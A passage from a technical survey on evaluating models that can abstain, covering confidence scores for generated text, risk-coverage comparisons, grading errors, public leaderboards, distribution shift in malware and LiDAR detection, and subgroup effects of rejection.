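- the number of test cases and errors, and the same two counts for the accepted answers at each quoted point on the curve;
- the formula for any area, including how it treats the left end, any rescaling and whether lower is better;
- the rule for tied scores and the size of the largest tied group;
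- the numerical precision of the confidence scores;
- an interval for each main comparison, with a statement of whether it is paired and whether it reflects new test cases, new training runs or both.

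## Comparing language models that can decline to answer

An image classifier gives a softmax score with each label, and researchers can check the label against a list. Free text from a language model is harder to evaluate. The model assigns a probability to each word, so researchers must decide how to combine these into one confidence score. The model may also write "I don't know" with no threshold for the operator to adjust. And someone has to judge whether "the early 1900s" is correct when the reference answer is 1904. How researchers handle each of these problems can change which model or method ranks first.

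### Confidence scores for generated text

A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ to a question $q$, the log-likelihood and its average per token are

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}.$$

Either the sum or the average of the token log-probabilities can be the confidence score, but the two may rank answers differently. A two-token answer with probability 0.8 per token has a joint probability of 0.64, while a six-token answer with probability 0.9 per token has 0.53, so the sum favours the shorter answer even though the average favours the longer one. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages over only the tokens of the final answer,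 excluding the reasoning before it.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, but they compete with each other for probability. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring agreement in meaning:

1. Sample several more answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues sample ten.
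2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the share of answers in each group and then the entropy of these shares, which serves as a confidence score in the same way as softmax entropy.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, it is 0.80. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the system's final answer gets the same confidence whether it matches the group of seven or the group of one. Entropy also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, although its internal state still shows signs of uncertainty.

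Stated confidence needs only a prompt, so it works even when the operator can't see the token probabilities. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) cites earlier findings that the stated figure depends heavily on how the prompt is written. A model that nearly always states 90% or 95% also gives large groups of answers the same score.

In a self-check, the model sees the question again together with its own answer, and a new prompt asks whether the answer is true. The score is

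$$\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True})+p(\text{False})},$$

where the probabilities are those of the model's next word. This costs one more pass through the model, while semantic entropy costs ten more answers and the comparisons between them. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but someone must first train it on answers already marked right or wrong.

A separate model can also supply the confidence score. Abdaljalil and colleagues split each scientific claim into conditions and had a second model estimate how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. Their confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the critical conditions. This makes sense for refuting a claim, since one contradicted condition is enough, but less sense for confirming one, because every critical condition has to hold. One strongly supported condition gives the whole claim high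 confidence even if another only just passes.

### Is a self-check worth the second pass?

Phalod compared self-checks with the two likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The five models were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model scored the options of a multiple-choice question by likelihood, and the option with the highest score became its answer. This makes it clear which answers are right, but the results may not carry over to answers written as free text.

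The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the most useful self-check.

| | Average likelihood | Self-check | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, error at 80% coverage | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, error at 50% coverage | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, failure AUROC | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA, error at 80% coverage | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
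| TruthfulQA, error at 50% coverage | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |
| TruthfulQA, failure AUROC | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |

The self-check is much better than average likelihood on ARC-Challenge and slightly better on TruthfulQA. Summed likelihood is a more demanding comparison because it needs no second pass. It beats the self-check at every coverage level on TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge, its error is lower than the self-check's at 80% coverage but higher at 50%.

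The last column, however, reflects more than the confidence score, because summed likelihood also chooses the answers. On ARC-Challenge, the accepted answers at 80% coverage are right for 61.2% of all questions (0.80 × 0.765). Average likelihood gets only 60.2% right at full coverage, so some of the advantage comes from better answers. Phalod applied the self-check only to answers chosen by average likelihood. Applying it to those chosen by summed likelihood might have beaten every column in the table.

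Self-checks made failure detection worse in some other models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B's failure AUROC fell from 0.562 with average likelihood to 0.363 with a self-check, so its wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence scores than its right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the self-check as an audit raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did worse with a self-check on both tests, but it answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for any score to detect. An operator would have to test a self-check on the intended model and task before relying on it.

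### One point against a curve

Developers can also train a model to decline. TruthRL, for example, is a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The trained model declines some questions and answers the rest, which gives one coverage and one selective risk rather than the whole curve that comes from varying a threshold.

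Comparing the two by how often they are wrong can mislead. Suppose a trained model answers four of the ten questions that system C answered, and gets one wrong.

| | Trained model | System C, no threshold | System C, four most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Right | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 30% | 0% |

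The trained model looks safer than system C without a threshold on both measures in the last two rows, but only because it answers fewer questions. When system C also answers just four questions, it makes no mistakes. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model could lower the share of all questions it answers wrongly by declining questions at random.

They therefore compare risk at matched coverage. If the trained model answers $k$ questions, the other system's $k$ most confident answers are accepted in the sense of the threshold, and the two selective risks are then comparable. The remaining difference can have two causes: the trained model may give better answers, or it may decline the right questions more often. Zhang and colleagues separate them with the identity

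$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

For example, in their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answers 72.7% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the starting model gets about 398 wrong, and every method in the table declines 273.

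| Method | Errors avoided by declining | Net errors corrected | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token probability | 119 | 0 | 278 | 38% |
| Threshold on self-check | 206 | 0 | 192 | 26% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 237 | 0 | 161 | 22% |
| TruthRL | 235 | 45 | 118 | 16% |

TruthRL has the lowest risk, but it is no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its whole advantage over semantic entropy comes from the 45 errors it corrected. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is based on the starting model's errors, so if training taught the model the answer to a question that it still declines, the identity counts this as a good decision.

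### Training for accuracy and adding a threshold

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. The table gives average selective risk at each trained method's coverage. R-Tuning trains a model to add a statement of certainty or uncertainty to its answers. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method like TruthRL, with rewards that adjust during training.

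| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the untrained starting model with a threshold, which a comparison of refusal rates would not have shown. The result against TruthRL was closer. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and accuracy training with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. These included all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, accuracy training with a probe had the lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was slightly higher.

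Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less useful, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe stayed more useful because the researchers retrained it on the new model. In many cases failure AUROC fell while AURC improved, since the gain in accuracy outweighed the poorer ranking.

The threshold also gives the operator more control over coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings. An operator could add a threshold to TruthRL, but this can only withhold more answers, because the model produces no answer to the questions it declines. With such a threshold, TruthRL sometimes did better than accuracy training at low coverage, so training to abstain may still help there.

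A model can attempt about the right share of questions and still choose the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% in at least one of five attempts. Yet its decisions were right only 79.0% of the time, whereas attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

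Such training can also make the answers worse. When Yang and colleagues trained six models to output only the decision, the models kept on average about a third of their original performance in mathematics. They kept all of it when trained with reinforcement learning. A study that reports only how well a model judges its limits would miss this loss.

### Errors in the correctness labels

All of these risks depend on marking each answer right or wrong, which researchers usually leave to a program. Many programs compare words. ROUGE-L, for instance, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If the series has $s$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $k$, the score is

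$$\frac{2s}{m+k},$$

and an answer counts as right above some cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. With the reference "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails at both cut-offs. With the reference "Barack Obama", the answer "Michelle Obama" scores 0.5 and passes at both if the cut-off itself counts as a pass.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a language-model judge with human verdicts on 200 answers. The judge had an agreement score of 0.72 with people and ROUGE-L had 0.14. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. They then used both graders to test methods for detecting wrong answers. These are failure AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open:

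| Confidence score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Effective rank and EigenScore are based on the model's internal states. Semantic entropy ranks last of the four under one grader and first under the other. Perplexity fell 31% from its original 0.852. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. The problem was also smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity averaged 0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under the judge. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which appeared two months later, still uses word overlap, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.

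Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why grading errors can change the order of methods. Random errors do limited harm. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the answers marked right are really wrong, a share $\beta$ of those marked wrong are really right, and these mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC}-\tfrac12=(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{true AUROC}-\tfrac12\right).$$

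With 10% errors of each kind, a true value of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Every method's value moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the order of the methods stays the same.

The ranking can change when the grader and the confidence score share a bias. Summed likelihood gives long answers low confidence, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. The score therefore appears to detect errors, although both it and the grade only reflect length. Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders. Scores that measured only answer length did well under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges. These judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend them, but warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the confidence score, because it may make the same mistakes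 in both roles.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 outputs. It accepted one output that it should have rejected and rejected 25 correct answers, so the selective risks in their tables are probably somewhat too high. It wrongly rejected answers at about the same rate before accuracy training, after it, and in TruthRL (8, 9 and 8 per 100 outputs), which suggests that the comparison is fair. But 100 outputs per group are too few to rule out a difference in that rate as small as the 1.5-point lead over TruthRL.

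Graders also need a rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while Zhang and colleagues count it as an abstention. The same responses could therefore produce a higher error rate in the first study than in the second.

### Public comparisons of frontier models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a regularly updated comparison that allows for abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and a language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for these four counts, the published figures are

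$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score gives an error the same weight as a right answer, which is the penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. In November 2025, the best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. The leading figures are much higher even so:

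| Figure | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy, with abstentions counted as failures | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Willingness to answer without knowing the answer | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| Net score | Accuracy and willingness to answer together | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined, so it differs from selective risk. A model that always declines has a rate of zero. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The rate is more informative for comparing models with equal accuracy. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so GPT-5 gave more wrong answers.

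A model can improve on one of these figures and get worse on another. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Its additional right answers outnumbered its additional wrong ones.

The published figures also allow a rough calculation of coverage and selective risk for two of the leading models:

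| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong among right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gives definite answers to only about 63% of the questions, compared with 90%. A comparison at matched coverage would keep only Claude Fable 5.1's most confident answers, up to 63% of the questions. If its confidence ranked the answers perfectly, none of the remaining answers would be wrong. If its confidence were uninformative, about 24% of them would be. The leaderboard has no confidence scores, so we can't tell from it where Claude Fable 5.1 falls between these limits. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in net score also depends on the penalty, and Claude Fable 5.1 would be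 ahead if the penalty for an error were less than about half the credit for a right answer.

Calibration error would show how closely the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but not how well they rank their answers from most to least likely to be correct. Measuring it requires an exam on which models state a confidence with every answer. A developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, may give a hallucination rate or a calibration error. Neither figure can be used to compare models' selective risk unless the card also gives coverage.

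Some public indices combine these figures into a single number. Raschka reports that Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. A model that declined every question would earn a third of the credit available from these two measures, as much as a model that answered every question and got half of them right. The grader seems to matter less here than in the studies of word overlap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading model for some of the index's tests in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

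Frontier models also decline questions for reasons other than uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions under its safety policy, and some testers pass these to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18% when refused questions were passed to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience went to Opus 4.8, so the published score measures the two models together. Policy refusals lower coverage without showing whether the model could have answered correctly, so a comparison of how well models recognise their own errors should count these refusals separately from abstentions due to uncertainty.

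## Whether the curve still holds when the data change

A risk-coverage curve describes the data it was measured on, but an AI system is soon used on different data. Malware authors, for example, keep changing their methods. Such distribution shift can make the curve misleading in two ways. The confidence scores can get worse at ranking correct answers above errors, or they can drift so that a fixed threshold accepts more or fewer cases than planned.

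Suppose system A's ten confidence scores run from 0.90 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. A threshold of 0.65 accepts six answers, one of them wrong. The system then answers ten new questions and again gets three wrong.

| New questions | Places of the wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in testing | 3, 7, 10 | 60% | 17% |
| Ordering worsens | 2, 5, 8 | 60% | 33% |
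| All scores rise by 0.10 | 3, 7, 10 | 80% | 25% |
| All scores fall by 0.10 | 3, 7, 10 | 40% | 25% |

When the scores drift but keep their order, the risk-coverage curve stays the same, but the system operates at the wrong point on it. Moving the threshold by 0.10 corrects this. When the order worsens, coverage and accuracy look normal while selective risk doubles, and the only threshold that brings the risk down to 17% or less accepts just one answer. Models also usually make more errors on changed data, as they did in FD-Shifts on tissue from another hospital. This raises the curve even if the scores and their order don't change.

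### Thirty months of Android malware

The AURORA study by Herzog and colleagues is a long test of both problems. Its main dataset, Hypercube, has 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The study trained ten malware classifiers on the 67,953 apps from 2021 and tested them on the later apps in order of date. Each month, a classifier labelled the new apps as malicious or harmless, received the true labels of 400 apps on which its confidence was low, and was retrained. There were 16 confidence scores in all. Twelve came from the ten classifiers, two of which had two scores each, and four came from configurations of Transcendent, a method that scores an app by how well it conforms to labelled examples of the predicted class.

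The researchers set a rejection threshold at the start of each month without using any labels. They chose the threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month, based on scores from the previous six months. They set the first threshold using scores from the first half of 2022, and the results cover the 30 months after that.

Accuracy says little when only about one app in ten is malicious, so the study uses the F1 score:

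$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{malware caught}}{2\times\text{malware caught}+\text{false alarms}+\text{malware missed}} .$$

The table gives seven of the 16 results. The rejection target was 11.7% of each month's apps on average.

| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | E-AURC × 100 | Failure AUROC, first and last six months | Apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 43.6% | 5.41 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 10.3% |
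| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 31.1% | 4.53 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin, conformal | 38.4% | 45.4% | 4.70 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 11.4% |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 25.8% | 5.36 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC, neighbour-based | 39.1% | 43.2% | 7.12 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 16.2% |
| CADE, softmax | 38.3% | 2.7% | 7.04 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 42.5% | 8.20 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 12.7% |

The classifier with the best F1 never had the most reliable ordering. In repeated experiments with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month, DRMD always had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin or its conformal version had the lowest E-AURC. Even with the best confidence score, only 30.6% of a month's errors were among the 400 apps with the lowest confidence, while a random choice of 400 would have caught 11.7%.

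Rejecting doubtful apps lowered F1 on the accepted ones for nine of the 16 scores. F1 can fall while the error rate improves, so this result is less bad than it sounds. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 40, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50 and an error rate of 8%. It then rejects the 60 apps it is least sure about, which are 30 of the malicious apps it caught, 15 it missed and 15 false alarms. On the other 940 apps, F1 drops to 0.29, but the error rate improves to 5.3%. If analysts then label the 60 rejected apps correctly, overall F1 is 0.69. Herzog and colleagues likewise warn that F1 on accepted apps doesn't measure detection after analysts' review. It does measure detection when nobody reviews the rejected apps.

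F1 also fell for every classifier, by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points a month, despite the monthly retraining. Failure AUROC fell for 13 of the 16 scores. HCC's neighbour-based score, which compares an app with similar labelled apps, ended slightly below chance.

On three older datasets, where the researchers ran five of the methods, monthly F1 fell only slightly, stayed level or rose. But the ordering could get worse even when F1 didn't, so an operator who tracked only F1 could miss the problem. On AndroZoo, one of the older datasets, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month with 50 labels a month, while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

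### How distance can give errors high confidence

CADE's distance score, which assumes that errors lie far from the training data, can fail in more than one way. The method turns each app into a point $z$ and places the training apps in groups: harmless apps, and the various malware families. For each group $c$ it computes a centre $\mu_c$, the typical distance $m_c$ of the group's members from that centre, and the spread $s_c$ of those distances. The uncertainty of a new app is

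$$U(z)=\min_c\frac{\big|\,\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert-m_c\,\big|}{s_c} .$$

Suppose harmless apps typically lie at distance 5 from their centre, with a spread of 1. A new malware app that resembles a harmless one lies at distance 5.1. Its uncertainty is at most 0.1, a very high-confidence score in CADE, and the classifier will probably label it harmless. A harmless app with an unusual design lies at distance 9 and far from every other group. Its uncertainty is 4, so CADE rejects it even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

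The formula also takes the smallest value over all groups, not just those that match the predicted label. An app can therefore get high confidence for resembling a known malware family while the classifier, a separate network, labels it harmless.

On two of the older datasets, though, CADE's distance score did better than its softmax score, with a lower E-AURC at every labelling budget. Both did poorly compared with DeepDrebin.

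An image's distance from the centre of its predicted class can be a weak guide to errors even when the data don't change. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* tested only ordinary CIFAR-10 images and makes no claim about distribution shift. Misclassified images were further from the centre on average, but distance had a failure AUROC of only 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax. This also made error guarantees harder to obtain. With a 5% limit on errors, 250 calibration images were enough to certify a softmax threshold that accepted 71% of the test images, but not enough to certify any distance threshold. With 1,000 calibration images, coverage was 85% for softmax and 62% for distance.

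### Guaranteed thresholds in rain and at long range

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens to a guaranteed threshold when conditions change. Their system finds cars in the output of LiDAR, a laser sensor on self-driving vehicles. It combines several separately trained networks and rejects a detection if the networks disagree about the car's position or have little confidence that there is a car. Patel and Jung chose thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections within a limit under one condition, then used them unchanged under another. They compared near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and two datasets with separately trained detectors, and tested each pair in both directions.

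If each frame (one scan of the surroundings) counts as an independent case, some thresholds broke their limits in all three kinds of change, including the moves to far objects and to rain. But frames from the same drive are closely related. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, they had too few to show that any threshold had met or broken its limit. The result is therefore only a reason for caution when applying thresholds to changed data.

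The AUROC did not fall in rain, so the ordering held up. But AUROC does not measure how many errors there are or where the scores lie relative to the threshold, so an operator who checked only the ordering would have had no reason to distrust the threshold.

Even thresholds that met the limit after a change weren't necessarily useful, because they rejected most of the correct detections. The limit applies to the average over frames, and a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. A threshold that accepts detections in only 4% of frames therefore meets a 5% limit even if every accepted detection is wrong.

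### Shadows in an unseen city

In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) studied models that mark shadows in aerial photographs, pixel by pixel. Their 4,500 photographs covered Chicago, Miami and Phoenix. They trained each model on two cities, tested it on the third, and compared it with a model trained on that third city. Leaving the test city out of training reduced the overlap between predicted and true shadow areas by 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the type of model.

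AURC worsened mostly on shadow pixels. Holding out the city raised it by only 0.006 on average for background pixels, but by 0.136 for shadow pixels. A smaller test with building outlines showed the same pattern.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that the confidence ranking still holds in a new city, but their AURC on shadow pixels can't establish this. They took only pixels that really are in shadow and sorted them by the predicted probability of shadow. A pixel counts as an error when that probability is below the cut-off, so this sorting always puts correct predictions ahead of errors. The rise in AURC therefore reflects additional missed shadows. An operator also couldn't sort the pixels this way without already knowing which ones are in shadow.

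Another of their measurements suggests that the ordering did get worse. The raw score for shadow fell by 0.85 on average where the model marked a real shadow, but by only 0.15 where it marked a false one. This brings the scores of right and wrong shadow detections closer together, which tends to make them harder to separate.

They also tested a remedy that needs no labels from the new city. They chose the coverage that halves the shadow error on the training cities and applied the same coverage to the new one. Shadow error fell in all nine combinations of model and city, by 20 percentage points on average. They note that the method cannot increase this error, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

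### Ranking whole navigation attempts

Some systems make a long series of decisions that succeed or fail together. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that steer a simulated robot to a named object. It gave each attempt a single uncertainty score and drew risk-coverage curves over whole attempts. It compared three models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, on 300 tasks split into five equal sets.

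The score predicts the robot's distance to the goal from its recent movement and adds uncertainty when the prediction is wrong. It also penalises detours, reversals and a lack of overall progress. On the hardest set, which has long tasks, GPT-4o succeeded only 16.7% of the time. The E-AURC on that set was 0.01 with this score, compared with 0.36 for the entropy of GPT-4o's actions and 0.29 for random scores.

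The near-perfect ordering persisted on harder tasks, but the study did not test the fitted score in a new environment or on changed data. The ordering is also less surprising than it looks, because the score nearly contains the outcome. An attempt succeeds if the robot gets within one metre of the goal, and the score includes the share of the starting distance the robot covered by the end. A robot that starts 8 metres away and stops at 0.8 metres gets a penalty of 0.1 for progress, while one that stops at 6 metres gets 0.75. Darabi and colleagues suggest using a running version of the score to stop or redirect the robot, but they didn't test one. Their results don't show how early it could detect a failure, or how well it would work where the distance to the goal is unknown.

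### What each remedy needs to know

The simplest remedy for drifting scores is to recalculate the threshold from recent scores, as AURORA did each month. It needs no labels. Herzog and colleagues compared three versions, all with a target of 400 rejections a month:

| Average rejections per month | Threshold fixed in mid-2022 | Recalculated from all past months | Recalculated from the last six months |
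|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 104 | 163 | 333 |
| DeepDrebin, conformal | 288 | 349 | 397 |
| CADE, distance | 196 | 276 | 462 |
| HCC, neighbour-based | 1,159 | 867 | 570 |

The six-month version came closest to the target for most scores. Some of the shortfall with a fixed threshold came from a drop in new apps, from about 5,600 to 1,700 a month, rather than from drifting scores. With a fixed threshold, however, HCC's neighbour-based score rejected 38% of all apps. Its F1 of 53.7% on the accepted apps looked excellent because so many difficult apps had been passed to analysts. With the six-month version, its F1 was 43.2%.

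Recalculating the threshold on the new data restores the planned number of rejected cases, but it does not control the error rate. If the confidence scores have become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, more of the accepted answers will be wrong.

Another remedy is to reweight old labelled cases so that they resemble the new data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends error control to changed data in this way. Each old case gets the weight

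$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common such inputs are now. Suppose 10% of the old LiDAR frames were from rain and half of the new ones are. Each old rain frame then gets a weight of 5 and each clear one 0.56. A common rule for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, says that 1,000 old frames with these weights are worth only about 360. The paper likewise notes that large weights may require more calibration data.

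Reweighting needs an accurate estimate of how the inputs have changed, and the old data must contain every kind of input that now occurs. Reweighting also assumes that the probability of an error on a given input hasn't changed. If rain in the new city hides cars in a way that the old recordings don't reflect, giving the old rain frames more weight won't help. Many guarantees don't cover changed data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, makes no claim of robustness to shift and uses a changed set of photographs only as a stress test.

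A separate score for detecting unfamiliar inputs needs examples of familiar ones, and it works only if the inputs that cause new errors look unfamiliar. It is therefore of little use against malware that resembles harmless apps. Combining such a score with confidence can also make results worse, as the fused score in *ShiftGuard* did.

The most direct remedy is to label cases from the new population and measure the curve again. This takes more labels when the error rate is close to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, an operator needs 179 accepted cases for an 80% chance of certifying the system at 95% confidence. If a shift raises the true error rate to 9%, the operator needs more than 5,000, even though the system still meets its limit.

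### Why monitoring without labels misses confident errors

An operator needs no labels to track the share of cases that a system accepts. A sudden change in that share shows that the scores have drifted, but not whether more answers are wrong. Errors can also increase while the share stays steady.

Suppose a malware classifier is confident enough to answer for 800 of 1,000 apps in January, and 8 of those answers are wrong. By June, malicious apps with identical features have replaced 72 of the apps it correctly labelled harmless. The classifier gives the same 800 answers with the same confidence, but 80 are now wrong, so selective risk has risen from 1% to 10%. No monitor that uses only the inputs, answers and confidence scores can detect this change, because all three are the same as in January. It would have to assume that confidence still tracks correctness as it did then, and that assumption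 no longer holds.

Real changes usually alter the inputs somewhat, but the acceptance rate may not reflect this. Over 30 months in AURORA, DeepDrebin's conformal score rejected 11.4% of apps, almost exactly the target, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and F1 fell by 1.33 points a month.

To find confident errors, someone has to check a random sample of accepted cases. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about one error in January and ten in June. A rise from 1% to 2% would be much harder to detect, because the sample would contain only about one more error. The labels that a system collects for retraining usually can't replace this check. AURORA's classifiers selected the apps with the least confident predictions for labeling, and those labels are little help in estimating the error rate among the apps they accepted.

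## Error rates of subgroups and the handling of rejected cases

Selective risk is an average over all accepted answers, so a risk-coverage curve can improve while the system gets worse for some of the people it serves. The curve also leaves out what happens to rejected cases. In medicine, a clinician usually decides these cases and can also make mistakes.

### Groups that rejection harms

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five data sets in which a classifier can get most cases right by relying on a misleading clue. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

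The table describes the worst group in each data set, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not | Medical device in the image | Mixed |
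| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

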